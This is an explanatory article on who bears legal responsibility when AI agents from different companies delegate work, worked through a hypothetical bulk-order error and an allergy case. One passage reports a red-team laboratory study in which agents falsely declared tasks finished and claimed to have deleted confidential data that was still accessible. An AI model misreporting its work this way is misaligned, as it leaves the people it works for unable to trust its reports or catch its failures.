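# Who answers when AI agents from different companies delegate work to one another

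## What happens when one company's agent hands work to another's?

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal. It can use a tool, which is a program or data service that answers the agent's call but chooses no steps of its own. For example, an agent might look up a price in another company's database. An agent can also give part of its task to a second agent, which decides how to do the work and may give part of it to a third. A handoff occurs each time an agent calls a tool or gives work to another agent, and a delegation chain is the sequence of agents and tools through which one task passes. The orchestrating agent is the first in the chain. It receives the task, splits it up and chooses which other agents and tools to call.

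The links in a chain of delegation can belong to different companies. A shop might buy an ordering agent from one firm, and that agent might rely on a second firm's agent to find suppliers, using stock figures from a third firm's database. If the result causes a loss, someone has to compensate whoever suffered it, and the companies then have to settle who bears the cost. Law, contracts and the companies' own records all help determine who is responsible, but they can point to different companies.

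### The parties

The model developer trains the AI model inside an agent. The agent vendor builds the agent around that model and supplies it to customers. Most such vendors take their models from outside developers or adapt open-source ones (Gabison and Xian, 2025, *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*). A tool vendor supplies a program or data service that agents call. The deployer is the company or person that puts an agent to work for its own purposes, and the user is whoever types the instruction, often an employee of the deployer. Outsiders have no contract with anyone in the chain but can still be hurt by its actions, such as a customer whose personal data an agent sends to the wrong address.

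One company can fill several of these roles, and writers use the role names differently. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents at work in a live laboratory, calls the company behind the model the "provider". *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026), a study of how agents find one another, uses the same word for the organisation whose agent takes on the delegated work. A duty on "the provider" could therefore apply to either company, depending on the definition.

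### An order for cushions

In a hypothetical case, a retailer tells Vendor A's ordering agent to buy 1,000 cushions for about $10,000. The order must be cancellable, and the agent may spend no more than $20,000. A's agent asks Vendor B's sourcing agent to find a supplier and draft the order. B's agent calls Vendor C's stock-data tool to find out how the supplier packs its cushions.

C's tool wrongly returns a pack size of one, so B's agent drafts an order for 1,000 packs. The supplier packs cushions in tens, so the order comes to 10,000 cushions. B's agent also drops the condition that the order be cancellable. The draft goes back to A's agent with a total of $100,000, and A's agent pays without checking that total against the limit. The payment makes the purchase final. The retailer has the $10,000 worth of cushions it wanted and a surplus that the supplier will not take back. If we assume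 for simplicity that nobody else will buy the surplus, the loss is $90,000.

| Company | What it supplied | What went wrong | What would have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | Ordering agent | Paid $100,000 without checking the limit | Comparing the total with $20,000 before paying |
| Vendor B | Sourcing agent | Dropped the cancellation condition | Keeping the condition, so that the retailer could cancel |
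| Vendor C | Stock-data tool | Gave a pack size of one instead of ten | Returning the right number |

The retailer has a contract only with A. A has one with B, and B has one with C. The retailer may never have heard of B or C.

### What passes between the companies

Two open standards cover the two kinds of handoff. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 for calls from an agent to a tool, and Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 for delegation from one agent to another. In August 2026, A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, a neutral host for such standards. Common protocols spare businesses from building a custom connection for every pair of systems, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). The two protocols can work together, as in a retail example from IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?*, where an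 inventory agent reads stock levels through MCP and an order agent then uses A2A to deal with parties outside the shop.

B's call to C would run under MCP. B's software first requests a list of the tools C's server offers. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, each entry in the list has a name, usually a description in ordinary language, and a schema, a formal list of the inputs the tool expects. B's model uses these entries to choose which tool to call. The call can be very short. A sample request in the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement contains little more than the protocol version, the tool's name, a search term and the name of the calling program. For the cushions, a product code would be enough. C's server therefore never receives the retailer's budget, the requirement that the order be cancellable, or any indication that a wrong pack size will cost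 someone $90,000.

The reply comes back as text or structured data. A tool vendor can also publish a schema for the output, and the caller should check the result against it. That check covers only the form of the result, so C's wrong answer would pass, because one and ten are both whole numbers. The documentation also recommends that a person be able to refuse any tool call and that callers log their use of tools, but it uses "should" for both and reserves "must" for binding requirements.

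A's handoff to B would run under A2A, which standardises four things, as Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, sets out:

- The agent card is a file in which an agent's owner describes what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in.
- The message carries the request, as text, files or structured data.
- The task is the unit of work, with an identifying number and a current state.
- The artifact is the finished product, here the draft order.

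A's agent reads B's card, logs in and sends a message, and B's side opens a task. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) lists the states a task can move through, including submitted, working, completed, failed and rejected. Another state, "input required", pauses the work until the caller supplies more information. B's agent could have used it to ask whether a final sale was acceptable, but the protocol didn't require it to.

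A's agent cannot see how B's agent does the work. Ghumare writes that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque, so the caller has no access to its tools, memory, model or plan. An early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* listed among the standard's aims that agents should be able to cooperate without access to each other's internal state. The design suits competing companies, since neither has to open its software to the other. It also means that A cannot see B's call to C. But A's agent does receive the draft order, with its terms and total, so B's opacity did not cause the failure to check the $100,000 total against the $20,000 limit.

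The state "completed" is the other agent's own report, which can be wrong. In the laboratory study by Shapira and colleagues, agents running on models from early 2026 declared tasks finished when the machines they worked on showed that they weren't. Some reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. Twenty researchers were trying to make those agents fail, so the study shows that false reports happen but not how often they happen in ordinary use.

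Eon, a cloud data company, found a different gap in ordinary use, after putting three of its own specialist agents behind A2A. Eon reports in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that the protocol carries neither the identity of the person asking nor enough about an answer's source for a second person to check it. Eon would choose A2A again. But if a firm needs additions to trace answers among its own agents, A will need them at least as much to trace a pack size back through B to a company it has no dealings with.

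Conditions on an order are easily lost for a related reason. The retailer tells A that the order must be cancellable, but B learns this only if A's agent writes it into a new message, and B's agent must then include it in the order. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) explain this kind of failure with a term from the study of organisations, the "zone of indifference", which is the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. They argue that present-day agents comply with nearly anything that does not trigger a safety filter, so a small mismatch of intent passes quickly from agent to agent. They want agents to stop and query requests that seem harmless but are ambiguous in context. They also want stricter safeguards for steps that nobody can undo, such as a financial trade, than for drafts. Their argument rests on an analogy with human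 organisations rather than on experiments, but it fits the cushion order well, because every step before the payment was a draft that could still be changed.

### How common such chains are

Agents now call tools very commonly. The Model Context Protocol announcement of July 2026 reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the protocol's main software kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts the figure at over 400 million, after a fourfold rise during the year. Downloads are a loose measure, because automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly and a company can use it entirely in-house. The July announcement also gives more direct evidence, though from a single company speaking at a product launch. At Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, agents now make nearly 20% of interactive queries each month.

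MCP servers appear to be numerous but often short-lived. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security study, cites an estimate of more than 21,000 MCP endpoints reachable over the internet in May 2026, and treats it as a lower bound. Its own scans confirmed only about 640 that responded. Of 464 servers found in one scan, 193 were unreachable in the next, about three days later. Many of these were probably temporary deployments on shared hosting. Still, a company investigating a failure a month later may find that the tool involved no longer exists.

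Claims about delegation between agents are less well supported by measurements. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports production use in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations. However, this is the host organisation's own press release, and organisations can support a standard without using it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) gives more specific examples. Huawei uses A2A to connect its phone assistant to the agents inside other apps, and Tencent is connecting WeChat to phone makers' assistants so that users can start messages and calls through them. Google Cloud and PayPal are extending the protocol to shopping, with one agent for the buyer and another for the merchant.

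Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains for agent cards and found 310 valid ones. The search could not find agents whose addresses companies exchange privately or list in a closed registry, which presumably account for a good deal of business use. Together, the figures suggest that companies' agents do hand work to one another in 2026, mostly where the companies already know each other, and that an open market in which agents hire those of unfamiliar companies has barely started.

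### Four meanings of "responsible"

Someone who asks who is responsible for the $90,000 may be asking any of four things.

A common test for who caused a loss is to remove one act at a time and see whether the loss would still have happened. Here, correcting any one of the three errors would have prevented the loss, so the test identifies A, B and C as causes but gives no ground for ranking them. It also can't set the amount each should pay, because if each company paid for everything it could have prevented, they would pay $270,000 in total, three times the loss.

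The retailer's lawyer is concerned more narrowly with liability to the victim, the legal duty to compensate the person harmed. The retailer's only contract is with A, so A is the natural target of a claim, although the trouble began with C's number. Whether the retailer can also claim against B or C depends on law outside the contracts.

If A pays, it may have recourse, which is the right to recover some or all of the money from others in the chain. A may turn to B, and B to C. Contracts often limit what one party can recover from another, so the company that finally bears the loss may not be the one most at fault. A low limit between A and B would leave most of the $90,000 loss with A, and a low limit between the retailer and A would leave most of it with the retailer.

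Finally, someone has to explain what happened. Only C can find out why its data showed a pack of one, and only B can establish where the cancellation condition disappeared. This duty to explain is separate from the duty to pay. A could reimburse the retailer in full without ever learning where the wrong number came from, while C might owe nothing and still hold the only record that shows its source.

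Tomašev and colleagues define intelligent delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task. Their definition describes how delegation ought to work. An A2A exchange transfers the task, but the card, message and artifact don't have to include any record of which of the other three went with it.

### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the same difficulty in government, which he called the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson argued for judging each official by his or her own contribution, with allowance for ignorance and compulsion. He rejected the familiar approaches of blaming whoever is at the top, which ignores subordinates who could have acted differently, and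 blaming the whole group, which obscures what each member did.

Thompson's approach separates the three vendors in the cushion case better than the test of cause alone. C's server had no information about the budget or the conditions. A's agent had both the limit and the bill, and needed only to compare the two numbers. But Thompson was writing about people, who can know things and be forced to do things. When a company's software acted alone, the plea of ignorance becomes a question of what checks the company should have built in.

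AI agents can choose their partners while a task is running, which Thompson's officials did not have to deal with. A ministry appoints its staff, and a manufacturer ordinarily chooses its suppliers, before the work begins. Srinivasan (2026), in a blog post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that when an agent selects other companies' agents during a task, no human has chosen the combination that did the work, and the deployer may not even know which agents took part. The agent may also have little evidence on which to base its choice. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues note that under A2A, an orchestrating agent can read a card and decide whether to use the agent it advertises without any human review. A digital signature on the card helps to show who issued it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the agent can do what the card claims.

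The arrangement determines how much human choice is lost. A2A doesn't prescribe how agents find partners, and a company can restrict its agent to a list its staff have vetted. In the cushion case, people at A had already signed a contract with B, and the software's only decision was to use B for this order. If an agent hired an unfamiliar company from a public card, its own company might have no negotiated terms under which to seek recourse. The retailer would be in much the same position either way, because it chose A and had no say in what came after.

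## When do an agent's words and deals count as the company's own?

The retailer has lost $90,000 only if it must keep the cushions. If the order does not bind the retailer, the supplier has to take the cushions back and return the money, and A, B and C have far less to argue about. Nobody at the retailer saw the order before it went out, and it was for ten times the quantity they wanted. Whether the order still binds the retailer depends on how the law treats the software that placed it.

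### Software as an instrument

The word "agent" causes some confusion here because it is also a legal term. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. An agent, such as a company's purchasing manager, owes the principal loyalty and care, and can make contracts that bind the principal.

The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) summarises US case law, and courts often follow it. Under its section 1.04, only a "person" can be an agent in the legal sense, meaning a human being or an organisation that can hold rights and owe obligations. A program can't hold rights or owe obligations, so it doesn't qualify. The Institute's commentary on the section treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even when it malfunctions in a way that neither the designer nor the user foresaw.

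US regulators currently take the same line. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, criticised human-like language about AI agents in September 2026 as an attempt to shield companies from liability. Ferguson compared an agent to a tool that does what someone tells it to. The Institute's point about malfunctions covers the 10,000 cushions better than this comparison does, since nobody told any software to buy them.

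Neither statement helps much when several companies use the same program at once. The retailer uses A's agent to buy cushions, and A runs that agent on its own machines and uses it to call B. If the program is an instrument, it could be the retailer's or A's.

### The user or the vendor?

In *Amazon v Perplexity*, a US appeals court had to choose between a user and a vendor. Perplexity, an AI company, makes the Comet browser, whose built-in AI agent, the Assistant, can shop in a user's password-protected Amazon account when asked. Amazon objected that the Assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and that using it broke Amazon's terms of service. It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that a district court barred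 the Assistant from Amazon's site on 9 March 2026. The district court considered that Amazon had not authorised the access and that its customers' permission was not enough.

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. The federal law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read that word to mean a person. They described the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). On their reading, the user, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon.

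The judges reached this result even though Perplexity's software was doing much of the work. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for moving around the site. The opinion, as excerpted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), acknowledges that the Assistant relies on both the user's direction and those instructions. The decisive fact was that every communication with Amazon passed through the user's machine, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. Cooley points out that the outcome might change if they did, or if the AI company had more control over the agent.

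That makes the ruling a weak guide to delegation chains. A's agent and B's agent would normally run on their vendors' servers and talk to other companies from there, with no retailer's computer in between. The judges also expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, such as claims for wrongful harm. Because they were reviewing a temporary order, they decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far.

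For now, a user's permission is enough to keep an agent like the Assistant from violating the anti-hacking laws in the states the Ninth Circuit covers. That permission does not override the user's contract with the site. Under a footnote in the opinion, Amazon can still control access through the terms its customers accept. In a comment published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could sue the users instead.

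The dispute has continued on that ground. On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected another request from Amazon (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. Amazon had just blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, for breaching its conditions of use. Both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law, as Constantin notes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). B's agent could meet the same obstacle if it collected prices from a supplier whose terms forbid automated visitors.

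### How a program makes a contract

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which the Uniform Law Commission drafted in 1999, covers electronic purchases in nearly every US state. New York is the exception and has its own law. The Act uses the phrase "electronic agent" for software that acts without a person reviewing each step, but the drafters made clear in their commentary that they thought of such software as a tool.

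Under section 9, an electronic record counts as a person's if it was that person's act, and the other side can prove this in any way. The drafters give an example close to the cushion order. If a company programs its computer to order goods when it receives stock information within certain parameters, a purchase order that the computer issues in the company's name is the company's act. But the program in that example does what its owner set it up to do, while A's agent went $80,000 over its limit.

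Under Section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or looked at the terms. According to the commentary, the necessary intention comes from programming the machine and using it. The retailer therefore can't avoid the contract by proving that its staff never read the draft.

Mistakes come under section 10, which is narrower than it first appears. It applies to changes and errors that occur in a transmission between the parties, and gives relief in two situations:

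- Both parties agreed on a procedure for catching errors, and only one followed it. That party can escape an error that the procedure would have revealed to the other.
- A human being makes a slip while dealing with a company's software, and the software offers no chance to correct it. The person can withdraw by giving prompt notice and returning the goods unused.

The ordinary law of mistake covers anything else. The retailer fits neither situation, because it had no error-checking procedure with the supplier, and software rather than a person made the mistakes. The mistakes also arose entirely on the buying side. A's agent sent an order for 1,000 packs with no right to cancel, and the supplier received it unchanged.

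The UN Commission on International Trade Law addressed unexpected actions more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), a template that has no force until a country enacts it. The parties can agree in advance to whom an automated system's actions are attributed. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party cannot rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

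The retailer could make a fair case on the first condition, because it had set a limit of $20,000 and its agent spent five times that. The second condition is much harder to show, because a wholesaler that receives an order for 10,000 cushions at the normal price has no obvious reason to suspect an error unless it knows how small the shop is.

### A price 250 times too high

*Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore case, shows how far a court may go in holding companies to a surprising automated deal. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 was a trading firm whose program traded there automatically. In April 2017 Quoine failed to update some of its systems, which cut off its pricing program from outside market data, and orders on the exchange dwindled. Quoine's software then wrongly flagged two customers who had traded with borrowed money as needing to close their positions, and bought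 ether for them at the best price available. The only offers left were B2C2's, at about 10 bitcoin for one ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2's programmer had set that price as a fallback for when the program lacked data.

Quoine noticed the trades the next day and reversed them, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine replied that the trades were void because the customers had made a fundamental mistake and B2C2 must have known it. But no one at B2C2 had been watching the trades as they happened. The majority of the Court of Appeal therefore looked at what the programmer had known or believed, from the writing of the program up to the time of the trades. The programmer had not chosen the fallback price believing that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, so the trades stood. Lord Mance, one of the five judges, dissented. He thought the court should have asked whether an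 honest trader who knew the circumstances would have recognised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's method suited B2C2's program because the program was deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produced the same output. Its programmer had decided what the price would be, so it was reasonable to judge the deal by the programmer's state of mind. An AI agent, however, chooses steps that nobody wrote down in advance, and in a chain of agents, the people who might have foreseen a deal could be spread over several companies. Lord Mance's approach avoids that difficulty because it does not depend on finding the right programmer. The UN model law is closer to his approach than to the majority's.

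The cushion order would probably be binding under either test. Unlike a price 250 times the market rate, a large order at the usual price isn't in itself a sign of error. The supplier's staff also had no reason to assume, when they set up their ordering system, that only a mistaken customer would order 10,000 cushions.

### A chatbot's promise

A company may also have to pay for what its software tells people. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page where the airline ruled out such claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay the difference.

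In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called the submission remarkable and rejected it. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and that Moffatt had no duty to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

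This tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. It held the airline liable to its customer for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which someone relies, so it did not have to decide whether the chatbot had made a contract. No supplier of the chatbot was a party, and the tribunal did not decide whether anyone should reimburse the airline.

### What UK regulators have settled

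On 9 March 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the United Kingdom, issued *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. Under this guidance, a business is responsible for an AI agent's actions just as it is for an employee's, even if someone else designed or provides the agent. One of its examples closely resembles Moffatt's case: a customer-service agent keeps giving people wrong information about their cancellation rights, and the business must fix the problem quickly. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

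The comparison with employees settles whether a business answers to its customers for its agent, but not whether it can recover the loss from its vendors. Employers seldom recover such losses from staff, but a company that buys a faulty agent will want to recover them from the vendor. The CMA advises businesses to think about compliance when they buy from a third party and to use its guidance in those discussions. If B's agent gave A's agent the wrong returns policy and A's agent passed it to a shopper, the retailer would answer to the shopper for both agents. The retailer's claim against A would depend on its contract with A and the general law.

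On 30 October 2026, four regulators that work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) issued a joint statement on personal AI agents, which act for individual people. The four are the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data protection regulator and the communications regulator Ofcom. By the regulators' own summary, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) explains how existing legal frameworks apply to these agents. Because the statement makes no new law, it cannot give a business a new right to recover money from a vendor. Personal agents also raise a problem that the employee comparison was not designed for. When a shopper's agent deals with a shop's agent, the shop answers for its own agent, but it isn't obvious that the shopper should answer for software that a large technology company supplied.

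Later documents address suppliers more directly. The DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers on 16 November to set out what the four regulators expect of firms that launch personal agents. A week later, the FCA said in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) that it has expectations about the conduct of technology providers and social media platforms, as well as financial firms. These expectations can lead a vendor to build a safer product, but they don't decide how much of a particular loss the vendor must bear.

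### Does A answer for B?

The law on human agents has a rule for delegated work that would help the retailer a good deal. Under section 3.15 of the Restatement, an agent may appoint a subagent to do part of what the agent agreed to do for the principal, and is then responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. If a broker hands a sale to a second broker, the principal can hold the first broker responsible for the second's mistakes without having to show that the first chose badly. The subagent also owes duties directly to the principal.

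The rule cannot apply to the programs, because neither is a person. It could apply to the companies behind them if the retailer established several things.

The retailer must show that A is its agent in the legal sense. If A agreed to buy goods on the retailer's behalf and follow its instructions, A looks like a purchasing agent that uses software. If A only licensed a program that the retailer's staff set up and ran, A looks like a seller of equipment, and the rule does not apply. A contract may say that A is no one's agent, but courts also look at the actual relationship.

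A also needed authority to appoint someone else. It may have had that authority because the retailer accepted terms that allow subcontractors, or because using outside sourcing services is normal in the trade. Authority is easier to infer for a firm like B, with which A's staff had signed a contract, than for a stranger whose agent card A's software found during the task.

Then A must have made the appointment. The instrument rule helps the retailer here, because if a program's acts belong to the company that uses it, A cannot say that its software, rather than A, picked B. B must also have agreed to act for A's customers. Finding a supplier and drafting an order in a customer's name comes close to that, although B could reply that it sold A a service and never agreed to represent anybody.

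If the retailer succeeds on each point, A answers for the missing cancellation condition as well as for its own failure to check the total. The rule is unlikely to reach C, because a tool that returns a pack size to anyone who asks does not act on the retailer's behalf, any more than the publisher of a trade catalogue does. So the rule for subagents can apply to companies that take on a customer's business and pass some of it along, but not to companies that merely sell software or data. Many vendors will say they only sell software or data.

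Responsibility also depends on who hired B. If A had only recommended B and the retailer had hired B directly, B would be a second agent of the retailer, and A would not answer for B's work. A marketplace that lets customers pick from a list of agents could use this distinction to avoid responsibility for the agents they pick.

### When a condition goes missing

An agent can have two kinds of authority. Actual authority covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, given what the principal has said or done. The retailer had asked for a cancellable order totaling no more than $20,000, so A had no actual authority to place a final order for $100,000. B had none either, if the condition reached it.

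Apparent authority depends on what the outsider reasonably believes. If a purchasing manager has a private limit of $20,000, a supplier that knows only the manager's job title can usually still hold the company to a bigger order. The company's remedy is against the manager. A limit or condition lost at a handoff has the same effect as a private instruction. The supplier never saw the words "must be cancellable", so they did not reduce the authority A appeared to have or become a term of the sale.

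The outsider's belief must trace back to something the principal did, because agents cannot create apparent authority by vouching for themselves. If the retailer had registered A with the supplier or given A the login to its trade account, that would be enough, but a message from B's agent claiming to be buying for the retailer would not. This is harder to check in a delegation chain because A2A does not carry the original requester's identity.

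Agency law and the instrument rule could therefore give different answers. Under agency law, a human buyer with no actual or apparent authority does not bind the principal, but under the instrument rule a user may be responsible for whatever the tool does, because a tool has no authority to exceed. Courts have not yet settled which approach applies when one company runs an agent for another and the agent delegates work to a third.

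### Whether the $100,000 order binds the retailer

Under US law, the order most likely counts as the retailer's own if it went out in the retailer's name and the payment came from the retailer's account. The retailer used A's agent to buy cushions, and the agent bought them. It does not matter that no human read the terms. If a court instead treated A as the retailer's legal agent, A would normally have apparent authority because it used the retailer's name and account with the retailer's consent. The bank's terms may separately treat the payment as the retailer's own instruction.

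The law of mistake is the best remaining defence, though not a strong one. If only one party was mistaken, it can generally escape the deal only if the other side caused the error or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the deal would be unconscionable. The retailer would have a considerably stronger case if the supplier had sold it 1,000 cushions every spring for years, or if the wrong pack size had come from the supplier's data feed. It would also help if the retailer reported the error before the goods left the warehouse, since courts are more willing to undo a mistake before anyone has relied on it.

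The retailer should object as soon as it finds out, because even an unauthorised order becomes binding if the principal accepts it afterwards, and keeping the goods without complaint can count as acceptance. The retailer cannot approve the 1,000 cushions it wanted and reject the other 9,000, because under the Restatement a principal must ratify all of a transaction or none of it. Unless the supplier agrees to a compromise, the retailer must seek the $90,000 from A or from the companies behind A.

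## Who must compensate someone the chain has harmed?

Unlike the retailer, an outsider harmed by the chain has no contract to sue on and must rely on tort law, which covers wrongs that don't depend on a contract.

Suppose an office orders lunch from a caterer and mentions that one guest has a severe peanut allergy. The caterer, which is the deployer, takes orders through Vendor A's agent. A's agent notes the allergy in a comment and passes the order to Vendor B's menu-planning agent. B's agent shortens the order, drops the comment and passes the order to Vendor C's kitchen agent, which writes instructions for the cooks. The cooks make noodles in peanut sauce, nobody compares the dish with the original order, and the guest ends up in hospital. The guest's medical bills and lost pay come to $90,000, the same as the retailer's loss.

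### Negligence, one element at a time

Negligence is carelessness that causes harm. To succeed in a claim, the guest would have to prove four elements against each company separately: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage.

US law generally expects anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical injury to take reasonable care, whether or not a contract exists. The caterer owes that duty to the people it feeds. Vendors B and C probably owe it too, even though they had never heard of this guest, because they sell software for preparing meals and some diners have allergies. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) lists two duties that software developers typically have, which are to make reliable software and to give users adequate instructions for relying on it. A company that sold a general program for shortening text would have a better argument that it owed the guest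 no such duty.

Herbosch argues that the law requires only that the general category of harm was foreseeable, so a vendor could be liable even if nobody could have predicted exactly what its agent would do. B's staff could foresee that an agent that shortens orders would sometimes leave out something important, though they couldn't have known that it would drop this comment on this day.

US courts often weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent when deciding whether a company breached its duty. Under a formula Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, skipping a precaution is careless if the precaution costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose that without a check for missing allergy notes, B's agent has a 5% chance each year of causing a $90,000 injury, which is an expected harm of $4,500 a year. If the check would remove the risk, B was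 careless under this test to go without it at $1,000 a year, but not at $10,000.

| Company | What the guest could call careless | The company's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Caterer | Nobody compared the dish with the original order | The kitchen instructions mentioned no allergy |
| Vendor A | It put the allergy in a comment and never checked the final menu against it | It passed the note on, and B lost it |
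| Vendor B | Its agent could delete safety information while shortening an order | All such software makes mistakes, and A should have marked the note as essential |
| Vendor C | Its agent wrote cooking instructions without asking about allergies | It never received the note |

C has the strongest answer to a claim, and the caterer probably has the weakest. A deployer must choose an agent that suits the job and then supervise it, and Herbosch argues that more is expected of a deployer the better it understands the agent's limits. If A had warned the caterer that comments sometimes go missing, the caterer would find it harder to defend serving food without a check. Gabison and Xian argue that a company that carelessly picks an agent may be liable for negligent selection, but that when that agent picks other agents, the claim is more likely to be negligent supervision. The claim against the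 caterer would then depend on how it supervised A's agent while the agent chose partners.

In June 2026 a German court rejected Google's defence that people can verify its AI search summaries for themselves. The caterer would be making a similar argument if it said that the office should have checked the food. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) cites the ruling and warns that companies would have a reason to replace staff with software if doing so excused them from paying for mistakes.

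To prove causation, the guest has to show that careful conduct would, more likely than not, have prevented the illness. It isn't enough that any one of the four companies could have prevented it. Herbosch points out that even a well-trained agent sometimes gets things wrong, so if the guest complains that B trained its agent badly, B can reply that a better one might have dropped the comment too. The guest has a stronger complaint that B had no check to stop an order whose allergy note had vanished, because such a check would have caught this order however well the agent was trained. B's later carelessness is also unlikely to free A from liability, since Herbosch expects courts to give little weight to the argument that one party's negligence cancels another's.

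The guest can easily establish the last element, damage, because negligence law readily compensates physical injury, along with the bills and lost pay that follow from it.

### Why the retailer is worse placed than the guest

The retailer's $90,000 loss, by contrast, is purely financial, because nobody was hurt and the cushions are undamaged. The American Law Institute's Restatement on economic harm recognises no general duty to avoid causing such losses, and many courts bar negligence claims for them. One reason is that a single wrong figure in a widely used database could cause losses at thousands of businesses its owner has never heard of. Another is that businesses can divide financial risks by contract, and judges are reluctant to rewrite those contracts. Herbosch notes that product liability law applies the same limit more consistently than negligence law does.

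The limit matters little against A, because the retailer can sue A under their contract, but it will often defeat a claim against B or C.

Careless false statements are an exception, and Moffatt won against Air Canada on that basis. In US law, the exception generally protects a limited group of people whom the speaker means to guide, or knows that its customer means to guide. B has some reason to worry, since it drafted an order for the retailer to place. C probably isn't liable under the exception, because it answered a query about a product code and knew nothing about the retailer.

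### Product liability, and parts that software picks

The guest could also claim that the software was a defective product. Gabison and Xian explain that a person injured by a product can claim against any company in its supply chain. If the product departed from its own design, as a cracked bottle does, the maker can be liable even if it was careful. This is called strict liability.

AI errors seldom fit that description. Herbosch expects courts to treat most of them as questions of design. Under the leading US test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. One bad output doesn't prove a defect. In a claim against B, the guest could propose a separate allergy field that the agent cannot edit as the alternative design. Herbosch also suggests treating poor training data as a manufacturing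 defect, which would make strict liability apply, but no established case law supports this.

Whether an agent is a product remains an open question in the United States. Herbosch thinks courts will probably decide that it is. The argument that the vendor provides a service instead is strongest when the vendor runs the software itself and charges for the results, and many agents are sold this way. According to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), Florida's attorney general has already used a product liability theory in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

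Under the component-parts doctrine in US law, a company that makes part of a larger product is liable if the part was itself defective. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the finished product and the integration made that product defective. A firm that sells a sound valve is therefore not liable merely because a boiler maker fitted it to a boiler that runs at too high a pressure. The injured person's claim is against the boiler maker, because it chose the valve and designed the boiler.

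The doctrine assumes that somebody designed the combination. Srinivasan observes that when an orchestrating agent selects other companies' agents during a task, a court would have to decide whether the orchestrating agent's developer is the "assembler" of a product whose parts it never specified. B and C could argue that their agents did what their documentation described. B's agent shortens orders, C's turns menus into instructions, and no employee of either company helped combine them. If a court accepted this argument and also found that A had assembled nothing, no company would count as the maker of the dangerous combination.

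The doctrine fits badly only where software chose B and C. If A's staff had chosen them in advance and tested the three agents together, A would look very much like the boiler maker.

### The EU's new rules

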